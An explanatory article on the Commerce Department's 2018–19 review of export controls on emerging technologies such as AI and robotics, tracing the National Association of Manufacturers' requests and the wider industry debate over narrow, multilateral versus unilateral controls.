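# The National Association of Manufacturers and the 2018–19 proposal to control exports of emerging technologies

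## What did the Commerce Department ask in November 2018, and why did it matter to manufacturers?

The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) is a trade association that lobbies in Washington for companies that manufacture in the United States. It is the country's largest manufacturing association, with 14,000 members in every industrial sector and all 50 states, according to *Testimony of Linda Menghetti Dempsey* (Dempsey, 2018), given on NAM's behalf to the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission. Nine in ten members are small or medium-sized companies, according to NAM's 2018 annual report, *Keeping Our Promise*. On 19 November 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US controls on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, asked the public how to identify "emerging technologies" for new controls. Its candidates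 included robotics, 3D printing, advanced materials and artificial intelligence, all of which manufacturers sell, buy or build into their products.

### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the agency has jurisdiction over nearly every item in the United States, US-origin items wherever they are, and some foreign products that contain US parts or derive from US technology. Whether an item under that jurisdiction needs a licence depends largely on the Commerce Control List, where each sensitive item has an entry with its own classification number. An exporter looks for the entry that matches the product, checks whether it calls for a licence for the destination country, and then checks the buyer and the intended use. If a licence is required,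 the exporter must apply to BIS or qualify for a published exception.

Items that match no entry fall into a residual class called EAR99. Companies can export them to most customers without a licence, but not to embargoed countries, to certain barred users or for certain barred uses. The technologies in the 2018 notice were in roughly this position, and BIS wanted to know which of them belonged on the list.

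Controls on technology restrict more of what happens inside a factory than controls on goods do. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) defines technology to include information, tangible or intangible, "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item", such as drawings or an explanation over the telephone. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", and the employer needs a licence if it would need one to send the same technology to that person's home country. The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents. If BIS listed a metal-printing process and required a licence for China, an Ohio company that used the process would need a licence before a Chinese engineer on a work visa could learn it in the company's own plant, even if the company sold nothing abroad.

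NAM had complained about such effects long before 2018. In *Testimony of the Honorable John Engler*, Engler (2009) told a House subcommittee as NAM's president that a company could need a licence to send an email to its own foreign subsidiary, and that competitors in Europe and Asia were designing American parts out of their products. For the second claim, he cited only one unnamed European company and some contracts he had heard about. But the regulations do give foreign firms a reason to avoid American parts. A foreign-made product generally comes under US jurisdiction once controlled US content exceeds 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for the most restricted destinations. A firm that uses no US parts doesn't have to calculate this share.

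A control's effect also depends on how many countries apply it. The United States imposes unilateral controls alone and agrees on multilateral ones with other supplier countries, usually through a body such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members keep common lists of arms and dual-use goods. If a German or Japanese firm sells a comparable product, a unilateral control can make the American firm lose the order without keeping the product from the buyer. Congress accepted this point in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), whose statement of policy describes multilateral controls as the most effective and calls for limits on unilateral ones. The act also requires Commerce to have a process for judging foreign availability, meaning whether a foreign item is good and plentiful enough to make the U.S. control ineffective.

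### What Congress ordered in Section 1758

ECRA became law on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The previous export control statute had expired, so BIS had been running its regulations under emergency powers. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and Possible New Controls* (2018) called ECRA the permanent statutory authority for those regulations.

Section 1758 of ECRA, the basis for the November notice, grew out of a dispute about investment. Bills introduced in late 2017 would have let the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a government panel that reviews foreign investment for security risks, also review American companies' investments abroad that might pass technology not subject to export controls to foreigners. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export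 Controls* (2018), Congress chose to address the problem through export controls instead, with an interagency process and public comment.

Under the text of Section 1758, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the President must lead "a regular, ongoing interagency process" with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. Its task is to identify emerging and foundational technologies that "are essential to the national security of ..." and that older controls do not already cover. Congress defined neither "emerging" nor "foundational". The agencies must draw on public and classified information, on CFIUS reviews and on advisory committees, and they must take into account:

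- "the development of emerging and foundational technologies in foreign countries";
- the effect that the controls "may have on the development of such technologies in the United States";
- the effectiveness of the controls "on limiting the proliferation of emerging and foundational technologies to foreign countries".

Congress did not assign weights to these factors or make any one of them decisive, so the agencies could decide to control a technology even if they found it was well advanced abroad.

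Once the process has identified a technology, the Secretary of Commerce "shall establish appropriate controls". The Secretary can decide how strict they are, but must at least require a licence for exports to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. China has been under a US arms embargo since 1989, so even the minimum controls would apply to one of the largest markets for American manufacturers. Congress made exceptions for ordinary business. Commerce need not require a licence when a company sells a finished item that it generally offers to its customers, together with the associated technology. Nor must it require one when a company buys manufacturing services from a foreign supplier that has no right to use the technology for anything else, or for contributions to an industry standards body.

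Under Section 1758, the Secretary of State also "shall propose" each identified technology to the relevant international regime. If the regime has not added it within three years, the agency in charge "may determine whether national security concerns warrant the continuation of unilateral export controls". That review is optional, so a unilateral control does not lapse after three years, and no official has to justify keeping it. BIS also does not have to wait for allies before it acts.

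Manufacturers could find firmer support in ECRA's statement of policy. Under that policy, national security requires US leadership in "the science, technology, engineering, and manufacturing sectors", and officials must keep evaluating how controls affect that leadership. Ross emphasized the word "manufacturing" when he described the law to exporters in July 2019 (*Remarks by U.S. Commerce Secretary Wilbur L. Ross*).

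### The notice of 19 November 2018

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) was the first public step under Section 1758. It was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for comment that an agency issues before drafting a rule, so it neither proposed controls nor changed the law. BIS expected to follow it with proposed rules containing new entries for the Commerce Control List, on which companies could comment again. This process did not fully protect companies, because Section 1758 also lets BIS impose interim controls by informing a company that it needs a licence.

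BIS named 14 "representative" categories in which it hoped to find specific technologies for control.

| Category | Examples in the notice |
|---|---|
| Biotechnology | Nanobiology; synthetic biology; genomic and genetic engineering; neurotech |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | Eleven items, listed below |
| Position, navigation and timing | None |
| Microprocessors | Systems-on-chip; stacked memory on chip |
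| Advanced computing | Memory-centric logic |
| Data analytics | Visualisation; automated analysis algorithms; context-aware computing |
| Quantum information and sensing | Quantum computing, encryption and sensing |
| Logistics | Mobile electric power; modelling and simulation; total asset visibility; distribution-based logistics systems |
| Additive manufacturing | 3D printing |
| Robotics | Micro-drones and micro-robots; swarming; self-assembling robots; molecular robotics; robot compilers; smart dust |
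| Brain-computer interfaces | Neural-controlled, mind-machine, direct neural and brain-machine interfaces |
| Hypersonics | Flight control algorithms; propulsion; thermal protection; specialised materials |
| Advanced materials | Adaptive camouflage; functional textiles; biomaterials |
| Advanced surveillance | Faceprint and voiceprint technologies |

The entry for artificial intelligence and machine learning was the longest:

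- neural networks and deep learning (brain modelling, time series prediction, classification);
- evolution and genetic computation (genetic algorithms, genetic programming);
- reinforcement learning;
- computer vision (object recognition, image understanding);
- expert systems (decision support, teaching systems);
- speech and audio processing (speech recognition and production);
- natural language processing (machine translation);
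- planning (scheduling, game playing);
- audio and video manipulation (voice cloning, deepfakes);
- AI cloud technologies;
- AI chipsets.

The list covers most of artificial intelligence as of 2018. It includes methods that were already decades old, such as expert systems and genetic algorithms, and machine translation, which anyone could use free online. It sets no technical thresholds, although BIS often uses them elsewhere. Its entry for high-performance computers, for instance, depends on a measure of processing speed. Akin Gump pointed out that BIS had not defined any of the items or explained the security concern behind them. A manufacturer that used computer vision on its inspection line, or scheduling software in its plant, could not tell whether BIS had such uses in mind.

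The law firm did see one limit. It read the exercise as covering know-how, not physical goods or software, because ECRA and the notice both refer to emerging "technology". On that reading, "AI chipsets" meant the information needed to design and produce the chips.

BIS then put seven questions to the public:

1. How should it define emerging technology, so that agencies can identify it in future?
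2. What criteria would show that a specific technology within the categories is important to US national security?
3. What sources could it use to identify such technologies?
4. Which other general categories warrant review?
5. How far have these technologies developed in the United States and in other countries?
6. What impact would specific controls have on US technological leadership?
7. Are there other approaches, including a stage of development or maturity at which a technology would warrant consideration for control?

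It also invited views on whether to treat emerging and foundational technologies as separate types, and promised a later notice on the foundational ones.

Congress set the standard at "essential" to national security, and BIS used that word in parts of the notice, but questions 2, 4 and 7 refer to technologies "important" to it. Many industrial technologies are important to national security but far fewer are essential, so a company that wanted narrow controls had good reason to hold BIS to the statutory word. BIS gave some idea of what it meant, citing weapons, intelligence and terrorist applications and anything that offers "a qualitative military or intelligence advantage". Akin Gump noted that the examples left out the domestic economic concerns that the administration had treated as matters of national security when it restricted steel and aluminium imports.

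Manufacturers knew most about the subjects of questions 5 and 6, which correspond to two of the three statutory factors. Companies often learn from trade shows, customers and technical publications what their foreign competitors are developing. They can also estimate how losing a market would affect their research budgets. But BIS would publish all comments, so a detailed answer could reveal unreleased work to competitors.

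On the first question, Akin Gump's lawyers proposed that a technology count as emerging only if it was still immature, had an identifiable military or intelligence use, was outside existing multilateral controls, and was neither available nor under development abroad. The last condition is much stricter than the statute, which treats foreign development as a factor to weigh rather than a bar to controls. Applied strictly, it would probably have emptied the AI list, because researchers in many countries were working on almost everything on it.

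BIS did not seek to extend its jurisdiction to "fundamental research", which the regulations define as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, and on which they have accepted no proprietary or security restrictions. This exclusion protects university laboratories more than it does manufacturers. Once a company decides to keep a result proprietary, the result becomes subject to the EAR. Most industrial process knowledge is valuable because companies keep it secret.

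### The link to foreign investment

A listing under Section 1758 would also affect who could invest in a company, and on what terms. CFIUS applies stricter rules to businesses that deal in "critical technologies", a term with six parts. The first five cover items that the government already controlled, such as arms, nuclear equipment and dangerous pathogens. The sixth covers emerging and foundational technologies "controlled pursuant to section 1758", according to the October 2018 rules for a CFIUS pilot programme, as reproduced by CustomsMobile. No technologies fell under the sixth part in November 2018, but anything BIS put on the control list under Section 1758 would become a critical technology without a separate decision by CFIUS.

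For a business in one of the pilot programme's target industries, this meant a mandatory filing 45 days before an investment closed. The requirement covered controlling foreign investments and some non-controlling ones. A new entry on the Commerce Control List could therefore complicate a small robotics firm's next round of funding, even if the firm exported nothing.

### The deadline

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at first allowed 30 days for comments, until 19 December 2018. Akin Gump objected that the period fell in the holiday season and the busiest quarter of the business year, and that good answers would have to come from engineers and researchers who did not normally deal with export rules. Trade associations wrote to ask for more time. On 14 December, BIS published a second notice, also titled *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), which cited requests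 from the public and moved the deadline to 10 January 2019 without changing the questions. Companies then had 52 days in all, still fewer than the 60 BIS had given industry to comment on possible controls over spraying and fogging systems.

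## What did NAM ask for?

NAM first asked for more time to comment. On 28 November 2018, nine days after BIS published its notice, NAM and 13 other trade associations requested 90 days instead of 30. Their joint letter, which the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018) posted online, went to Richard Ashooh, the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration. The other signatories included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and biotechnology, software and car-parts groups.

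The associations argued that 30 days was too short for companies to research proper answers about such a wide range of technologies. They also argued that ECRA showed Congress wanted detailed information from the affected businesses. They accepted that the security concerns behind the law were legitimate and that they could comment again once BIS proposed a rule. They took no position on which technologies BIS should control.

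The signers of the joint letter had asked for 60 extra days, and in December the Bureau of Industry and Security granted 22. It did not name the groups that had asked for an extension, so the joint letter may have been only one of several causes.

### NAM's own comments on the notice

NAM also filed its own comments. A search did not find their full text, but *Defining “Emerging Technologies”*, by Lichtenbaum, Ban and Johnson, quotes two of NAM's requests in a survey of more than 230 comments. All three were lawyers at Covington & Burling, and Lichtenbaum had once held Ashooh's post at Commerce.

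NAM wanted BIS to review and update any new controls systematically, and to remove items that "no longer serve a specific national security interest". It also asked BIS to create a means of ongoing communication with industry.

Both requests concern how BIS would run the controls after adopting them. They don't settle which technologies should be on the list, although the word "specific" suggests a short one. A technology with only general military value would have trouble meeting that standard.

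The three-year review in Section 1758 was only optional, and the reviews NAM requested would have made up for that. Regular review matters more for emerging technologies than for most controlled items, because a process that is new when BIS lists it may be standard in factories a few years later. Regular contact with companies would help BIS notice such changes, since a single round of comments could only describe conditions in January 2019.

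Neither quotation mentions artificial intelligence. *What Is On The Horizon For Export Controls on “Emerging Technologies”?* (2019), by the law firm Debevoise, says that some commenters called AI and machine learning mature technologies unsuited to export controls, but it does not name NAM among them.

### The position NAM took in 2007

NAM had set out a much fuller position on export controls more than a decade earlier. Those older filings show what it wanted before BIS proposed to control AI, though it may not have repeated every point in 2019.

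In March 2007, the Coalition for Security and Competitiveness, which NAM had founded with more than two dozen other organisations, sent the President 19 recommendations for improving licensing at the State and Commerce departments, none of which required a new law. NAM had drafted them, according to its *NAM presses for updated export controls system* (2007), in which its president, John Engler, called the existing system "a relic of a different era". Engler later told Congress that he had met senior officials at the National Security Council, Commerce, Defense and State throughout 2007, and credited this lobbying with two presidential directives on export controls. In October 2008, Commerce announced rules to carry out a directive from that January, and NAM welcomed them, according to Quality Magazine's *NAM: Commerce Export Control Reforms Will Help Manufacturers* (2008).

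The most detailed statement of NAM's views from this period is an eight-page letter to BIS dated 1 November 2007. William Primosch, NAM's acting vice president for international economic affairs, wrote it in response to a BIS request for comments on the whole Commerce Control List. The list then covered more than 2,400 items, and Primosch (2007), in *Record of Comments*, complained that nobody had reviewed it systematically for over a decade. He mainly recommended restricting the list to products and technologies that were "cutting-edge and genuinely sensitive in terms of their military applications".

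This formula would not have exempted emerging technologies as a class, since they are cutting-edge almost by definition. A new robotics or AI technique would have stayed off the list only if it had no sensitive military use or buyers could easily get it elsewhere.

Primosch wrote that BIS should generally control only items that were not widely available in the global market. He objected to how agencies judged foreign availability. Under the regulations, a foreign item had to be of "comparable quality", but some agencies had insisted on an identical product, which very few American exporters could point to. Officials also ignored items available from countries in the same control regimes as the United States, because they assumed those countries restricted them equally.

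Primosch rejected that assumption. During the Cold War, the United States could veto its partners' sales through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The Wassenaar Arrangement gave it no such veto, and members differed in how they interpreted the common lists, issued licences and enforced the rules. To satisfy NAM, the allies would therefore have had to agree on a list and apply it in much the same way.

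Foreign availability is easier to judge for a product on sale than for a technology still in development. Engler's 2009 testimony partly addressed this problem, as he wanted officials to consider whether foreign firms could produce an item, even if they had not yet chosen to. This test suits emerging technologies better, but it would also exempt more of them from controls. A company would also find a rival's capability harder to prove than its sales.

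Primosch accepted that some unilateral controls might be necessary. He wanted them to meet a higher standard than multilateral ones, however, and proposed that agencies ask four questions about each:

1. What specific purpose does the control have?
2. Does it achieve that purpose?
3. What is its economic impact?
4. Does its benefit outweigh the harm to industry?

Agencies would then drop or at least modify any control that failed to achieve its purpose or whose harm to industry exceeded its benefit. The factors that Congress later wrote into Section 1758 partly overlap with these tests, but Congress did not tell agencies to drop a control for the second reason.

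To bring American and allied controls closer together, Primosch suggested starting from Wassenaar's "Sensitive List", a shorter list of the more sensitive dual-use items. He also wanted BIS to list its multilateral and unilateral controls separately, so that exporters could see which restrictions their foreign competitors also faced.

Both of the 2019 requests that Lichtenbaum and his colleagues quoted resemble earlier proposals in this letter. Primosch proposed removing every item from the list after four years unless officials could explain and justify a continuing threat. A committee led by Commerce would review the items, with advice from private-sector experts in each of the list's ten categories.

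The four-year limit was a stronger demand than regular review because a control would end unless officials acted to keep it. NAM had already narrowed the proposal by 2009, when Engler asked for automatic expiry only for unilateral controls.

Primosch's complaint about vague wording also applied to the 2018 notice. His example was an entry that required a licence to export to North Korea or Iraq certain industrial process control systems "designed for" the power industry. A manufacturer could not tell whether the phrase meant equipment made specially for power plants or any equipment that could work in one. It was also unclear whether a "system" included meters and valves. Software often determines what such equipment does, but the corresponding software entry required a licence only for exports to North Korea. The category names in the 2018 notice were even less specific, although BIS had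 not yet drafted any entries.

### Members that sell technology and members that use it

NAM's members include companies that make robots, 3D printers, chips and advanced materials, and many more that use these products in their factories. Export controls affect the two groups differently, and NAM's requests over the years reflect both groups' concerns.

Three weeks before BIS published its list, Dempsey (2018) told the Office of the US Trade Representative, in a filing on foreign trade barriers, that American manufacturers exported $1.35 trillion of goods, or about half of their value-added output. The comparison exaggerates their dependence on exports, because export figures include the cost of bought-in parts and materials and value added does not. Still, exports on that scale explain why a trade association would resist losing foreign customers. Dempsey also asked for US export administration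 rules that met legitimate policy goals while "minimizing disruptive impact on legitimate business", which was NAM's general stance at the time.

A company that only uses a technology has less reason to care about export orders for it, but it may still need to share know-how with a foreign subsidiary or a foreign engineer. In 2009, Engler had asked for new kinds of licence that would let companies move controlled technology to foreign partners and within their own US plants, provided they kept proper internal controls. He also wanted to replace the deemed-export rules with a simpler system. Such changes would help a carmaker that does not sell robots but wants to send instructions for a new robotic process to its plant in Mexico.

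Primosch pointed out that small companies export less, so they can devote fewer resources to working out whether a product needs a licence. In another letter to BIS for NAM, in *Record of Public Comments*, Robinson (2009) argued that controls can also hurt small suppliers that export nothing. When a large manufacturer loses foreign sales, it buys fewer parts from these suppliers.

Robinson used the same reasoning to dispute the government's estimate of how much trade the controls affected. Officials often cited the value of exports under BIS licences, which was $52.6 billion in 2007, or 5 percent of total exports. She replied that a foreign buyer who wanted to avoid one controlled part might reject the whole machine, so the licence figures left out many lost sales. Her argument is plausible, but she conceded that NAM could not easily quantify the losses. Her best-known examples of foreign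 firms advertising products without American parts came from the satellite industry. One member reported losing more than half of its foreign defence sales, but it blamed the State Department's arms regulations, which are separate from the BIS rules.

The members' interests can also conflict. A company that sells machine tools to China wants as few controls as possible, while one that relies on a secret production process may welcome rules that keep the process from Chinese competitors. NAM also represents defence suppliers, whose main customer is the US military.

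An association with such a mixed membership can agree on a fair procedure more easily than on whose product the government should restrict. In 2007, NAM commented on the structure of the list and the rules for applying it, and left comments on particular items to its member companies. It may have done the same in 2019, which would help explain why the requests quoted from its comments are about procedure.

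### Foundational technologies

On 27 June 2019, NAM and 26 other groups wrote to Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to request 90 days for comments on a notice about foundational technologies, the companion category to emerging technologies. BIS had not yet published the notice. The Motor & Equipment Manufacturers Association (MEMA), which also signed the letter, published extracts from it. The groups wrote that their work on emerging technologies had given them "a window into the complex dimensions of these proposed policy changes". They thanked Ross for the earlier extension and repeated, almost word for word, the case for more time that NAM and its allies had made in November 2018.

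Foundational technologies were potentially a larger problem for NAM's members, because the term was undefined and could plausibly cover established machinery and materials used across American industry. A company could argue that such equipment was too mature to count as "emerging", but that argument would not keep it from being listed as "foundational".

BIS published the notice on 27 August 2020, 14 months after the letter, and a follow-up on 9 October, according to the references in Business Roundtable's comments. SEMI, a trade group for the microelectronics industry, filed its comments on 9 November, 74 days after the first notice. That was more than twice the 30 days BIS had originally allowed for emerging technologies, but less than 90. NAM continued to make the same argument in other proceedings. In comments on metal tariffs, the National Association of Manufacturers (2025) told Commerce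 that even large manufacturers with compliance teams needed more time to prepare their evidence.

NAM also commented on the foundational technologies notice. Its newsletter *Global Manufacturing Economic Update* of 12 November 2020 (Moutray, 2020) listed the submission among NAM's current trade work, alongside monitoring US–China relations, but did not describe what NAM had asked for.

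## Does the case for narrow, multilateral controls hold up?

The case is strong when foreign companies can supply much the same technology, but weak when American companies are almost the only ones that have it. NAM's known requests concern procedure, but other groups set out the economic reasoning in full. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2019), the US chipmakers' trade group, filed 31 pages of comments with BIS. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, and the US-China Business Council, which represents more than 200 American companies, made similar arguments in shorter filings.

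### How a unilateral control can backfire

American companies had about half of the world chip market, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, and many chip buyers already kept at least two suppliers in different countries to guard against interruptions. These buyers could replace a restricted American product simply by ordering more from their second supplier. Business Roundtable expected European and Asian competitors to gain. It thought American companies would lose business even under a licence requirement, which stops short of a ban, because of the added uncertainty and expense.

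Some customers may go further and "design out" American parts. Equipment makers choose their chips long before they sell the finished machine, so a supplier that misses the design stage may lose several years of orders. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported that some multinational customers were already designing out American parts because they no longer trusted American companies to supply them reliably. But it attributed their distrust either to new controls or to "reasons unrelated to export control concerns", and it did not name or count the customers.

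Lost sales then reduce research. American chip companies spent an average of 18 percent of revenue on research and development, so at that rate a company that loses $100 million in sales has $18 million less for it. Companies could also lose researchers because of the deemed-export rules. The US-China Business Council predicted that foreign engineers would go to competitors in China, the European Union, India and Japan. It also warned that unilateral controls could speed up foreign development of the technology the United States was trying to withhold.

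On this reasoning, the Semiconductor Industry Association wanted BIS to impose unilateral controls only on technology exclusive to the United States and to delay new controls until the relevant multilateral body had agreed to them. It also wanted BIS to withdraw any unilateral control that the body had not adopted after three years, unless BIS had a compelling reason to keep it. The US-China Business Council also opposed putting any unilateral rule into effect before a multilateral body approved it. It wanted BIS to examine individual components within each of the 14 categories and leave finished products alone. Business Roundtable was more flexible and asked mainly that any unilateral period be short.

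The chipmakers also proposed a test for foreign availability. BIS would ask companies which foreign competitors could "readily step in and fill the gap", and would generally not control a technology if a company could name one and reasonably support the claim. According to Lichtenbaum and colleagues, the National Foreign Trade Council, another business group, proposed the same test in the same words. The test is practical because companies rarely know the details of a rival's unreleased work. But it gives considerable influence to companies that would lose sales under the control, and naming a rival is easier than proving that it could match the American technology. The Semiconductor Industry Association did accept that a technology unique to the United States was a "worthy candidate" for control.

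### The evidence behind the filings

All three groups represented companies with sales at stake, so their evidence matters more than their predictions. As evidence of foreign availability, the Semiconductor Industry Association attached a list of about 30 companies, including Huawei and Cambricon in China, Graphcore in Britain, and Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea. The list did not compare performance or price. It described the AI chips as mostly for inference, which means running a trained AI system, and listed only Huawei as having chips for both inference and training. This shows that competitors existed, but not that a Chinese buyer could replace the best American training chips.

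The groups' best historical evidence concerned satellites. After an apparent export violation in the late 1990s, Congress required the government to control all commercial satellite technology as strictly as weapons, whatever its sensitivity. This gave companies in allied countries a reason to build competing products without American parts. Business Roundtable cited an April 2012 report by the State and Defense departments, which found that the controls were harming the American space industry. This evidence is more persuasive than the filings' other claims because it came from the departments responsible for security. However, the satellite rules were about as broad as controls can be and applied to sales worldwide. The satellite case is therefore a good argument against controlling all of robotics or AI, but a weaker one against requiring licences to export one process to a few countries.

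Business Roundtable also cited a 2002 study of chipmaking equipment by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office found American policy on exports to China "unclear and inconsistent" because the rules did not specify what level of technology companies could sell. According to Business Roundtable, other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement did not enforce similar controls as a result, and American manufacturers lost sales to Japanese competitors while China still got the equipment. The case supports both precise rules and NAM's 2007 complaint about Wassenaar members.

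No group estimated how much a particular control would cost. The US-China Business Council wrote that fear of controls was already affecting company decisions, but gave no example. Confidentiality may partly explain the lack of detail. Some chip companies were reluctant or unwilling to put sensitive information in a public filing, and their association asked BIS for a private channel.

### A worked example

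The figures in this example are invented, except for the chipmakers' research share of 18 percent. Suppose a target country spends $1 billion a year on a certain machine, and the United States alone blocks all sales to that country for five years.

| | Rivals can fill the gap at once | Rivals need five years |
|---|---|---|
| US share of the target's purchases | 40% | 90% |
| US sales lost each year | $400 million | $900 million |
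| US sales lost over five years | $2 billion | $4.5 billion |
| US research money lost over five years | $360 million | $810 million |
| Machines the target goes without | None | $4.5 billion worth |

Industry's argument is about as strong as it can be in the market where American companies have a 40 percent share, because they lose $2 billion to their rivals and the target country has as many machines as before.

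Where American companies supply 90 percent of the target's machines, they lose more than twice as much, but the target goes without those machines for five years. The government has to decide whether the delay is worth the cost, which depends on what the machines do for the target's military. Companies can estimate the cost but know much less about the military value.

The last row assumes that rivals produce nothing extra until the five years are over. If they instead close a fifth of the gap at the end of each year, the target goes without $2.7 billion worth of machines, but American companies still lose $4.5 billion. By the sixth year, the control no longer deprives the target of any machines, and American companies face competitors that it helped create. A control like this needs an expiry date or a serious review, as NAM and others requested.

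A multilateral control solves only part of the problem. If every other supplier in the first market joined the control, the target would get no machines and rivals would not profit. American companies would still lose $400 million a year and the research that money paid for. So industry's complaint about lost research also applies to multilateral controls, although the loss is easier to justify when the control works.

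### Artificial intelligence as a category

Several groups made a separate argument about AI. Business Roundtable called it a "general purpose" technology with possible uses in nearly every part of the economy. Engine, a group representing startups, gave everyday examples in its *Comment on Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2019): spam filters, speech recognition on telephones and shopping recommendations. Engine found it hard to imagine how BIS could limit AI exports without reducing American exports in general, unless it defined AI narrowly. BSA, an association of software companies, pointed to age as well as breadth, writing that some of the listed categories "have existed for decades" (quoted in Cassella, *Export Control Comments Urge Caution*, 2019). Amazon told BIS that AI was "ubiquitous" and no longer emerging, according to Lichtenbaum and colleagues.

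These are good reasons not to control the whole category, but they do not rule out a control on one dangerous application or on systems above a technical threshold. Engine also weakened the foreign-availability argument by writing that the vast majority of the world's AI startups were American, including more than 650 with venture funding.

Where a list would restrict too much, BSA proposed controlling particular uses and users instead, according to FreightWaves' *BIS urged to ‘narrowly target’ emerging tech*. A company could then sell speech-recognition software to a foreign hospital without a licence but would need one to sell it to a military intelligence unit. The Semiconductor Industry Association supported such controls because attackers and defenders can sometimes use the same tool. BSA (2019) also wanted an explicit exemption for commercially available technologies and software, which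 would protect ordinary trade, although armies buy commercial software too.

Controls on users work only if officials can identify the users. Nazak Nikakhtar, a trade lawyer who carried out the duties of the head of BIS in 2019, told a House subcommittee that this was very difficult in China. In *Statement of Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar* (2023), she said that inspections there lasted only a few hours under close government supervision and restricted companies obtained goods through affiliates.

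It is also hard to get allies to adopt these controls. BIS's Entity List is its main list of foreign parties that need special permission to receive American goods. In *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024), Kevin Wolf, a lawyer for exporters who was Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration under President Obama, said that no other country restricted exports to the companies on that list. Industry's narrower alternative can therefore be more unilateral than an ordinary list of controlled products.

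The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which had no products to sell, gave BIS different advice for each layer of AI. In *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, its director, Matheny (2019), advised against most controls on AI software. He wrote that software is easy to copy or steal, and that because it is hard to define in law, careful researchers would share too little while others exploited the ambiguity. He made exceptions for narrow controls on products for police and intelligence agencies, and on tools for censorship and mass surveillance.

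Matheny considered controls on AI chips "not currently desirable" because they would encourage other countries to make their own. He cited the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. After American controls stopped Intel from supplying its processors, the builders used Chinese ones, and within a year and a half the machine was the fastest in the world. He estimated that Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars. However, a new processor usually takes more than a year and a half to design, so Chinese engineers had probably started before the ban, which then gave them a guaranteed customer.

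He recommended controls on the equipment used to make the chips. American companies had 47 percent of that market, Japanese companies 30 percent and Dutch companies over 17 percent, so three governments could restrict about 94 percent of supply. The machines were also difficult to copy or smuggle. One set of the newest lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, cost $120 million, and existing controls had not led buyers to develop substitutes. Industry said it wanted narrow, shared controls like these, although they would still reduce equipment makers' sales.

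### The case for acting alone

Allies may take years to agree, if they agree at all. In a 2022 Senate statement attached to her House testimony, Nikakhtar argued that European countries depended more on trade with China and that Japan and South Korea were geographically more exposed to China, so the United States could not expect them to act at the same time or in the same way. She thought the United States should act first and trust them to follow.

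Her main example was the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, which BIS put on the Entity List in May 2019. American companies had warned that foreign competitors would take over their sales. She said that companies in allied countries instead quietly reduced their own sales to Huawei, though no law required them to, and that Huawei's smartphone business collapsed.

That account leaves out a change in the law. In August 2020, according to Wolf, BIS extended its rules to foreign-made goods for Huawei if their makers used American technology, software or certain equipment derived from them, so many foreign suppliers were then legally obliged to comply. Huawei is therefore poor evidence that allies will follow voluntarily. The case does give good reason to think that a unilateral control can sometimes bind foreign competitors, a possibility the 2019 filings largely ignored. Wolf expected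 this power to fade as foreign manufacturers replaced American content and tools, so he accepted the design-out argument over the longer term.

Any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia, can also block additions to its list of dual-use goods, because the arrangement works by consensus. Wolf said that Russia and others had obstructed additions since 2021. If BIS had followed the chipmakers' advice to wait for the relevant body, Russia could have blocked American controls indefinitely. The obstruction began after the 2019 comments, but the consensus rule was already in place.

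Wolf proposed that the countries that make a technology act together outside the formal arrangement. By spring 2024, Britain, France, Spain and Japan had each adopted controls on items such as quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and 3D printers for metal parts. This method avoids a Russian veto, but the national rules did not match exactly, and the allies still had to be persuaded that controls were needed. At conferences abroad, Wolf heard comments such as "North Korea is a threat. China is a market." He said some foreign participants kept quiet because American controls gave their companies an advantage.

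Delay also carries a risk, because most companies in China can receive a new technology without a licence until BIS lists it. Nikakhtar considered technologies most vulnerable at an early stage, when nobody yet knows all their uses. A narrow definition might miss something important, or let a developer avoid the controls by making a minor change. She admitted that a broad definition could restrict more exports than security required, and suggested exempting allies.

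The Semiconductor Industry Association had answered part of this objection in 2019. It pointed to BIS's power to impose interim controls on particular transactions, and asked BIS to act quickly once it had justified a control. Interim controls work only if BIS learns of the deal in time. The association also expected the remaining gap to be very small, because existing rules already covered technology required to develop military items.

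Nikakhtar also disputed the foreign-availability argument. She argued that an American control is still of some use if the foreign company that makes a product is unwilling to sell it to China, or if its version is worse. The chipmakers' test was only whether a competitor could replace the American supply, so it did not fully address either point. The regulations required the foreign product to be of comparable quality, but she thought BIS applied that standard too loosely. NAM had made the opposite complaint in 2007.

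Nikakhtar argued that Chinese subsidies far exceeded anything American companies could earn in China, and that these companies could find customers elsewhere. She also doubted that they would relocate, since no other country offered a comparable business environment. But the United States could still lose research if companies kept their headquarters there and built their next laboratories abroad. Nikakhtar also cited an Australian study that put China ahead in 37 of 44 important technologies, including AI and robotics. If the study is right, American controls in many of those fields would withhold little that China doesn't already have.

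Wolf accepted unilateral controls where the United States has a unique advantage in a technology that matters to security, where a control prevents harm to soldiers, or where goods are used for human rights abuses. He expected other unilateral controls to work briefly and then help foreign competitors. He believed some were already causing American job losses, but said he had limited data to share. He told the commission that BIS could not settle the question either, because it lacked the resources to evaluate most of its controls properly.

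## What did BIS do after the comments?

BIS never issued a broad list of emerging technologies. It used Section 1758 to impose a few dozen precisely worded controls, nearly all of them agreed with other countries. From October 2022 it also restricted hardware used for AI, using other powers and usually acting before companies could comment.

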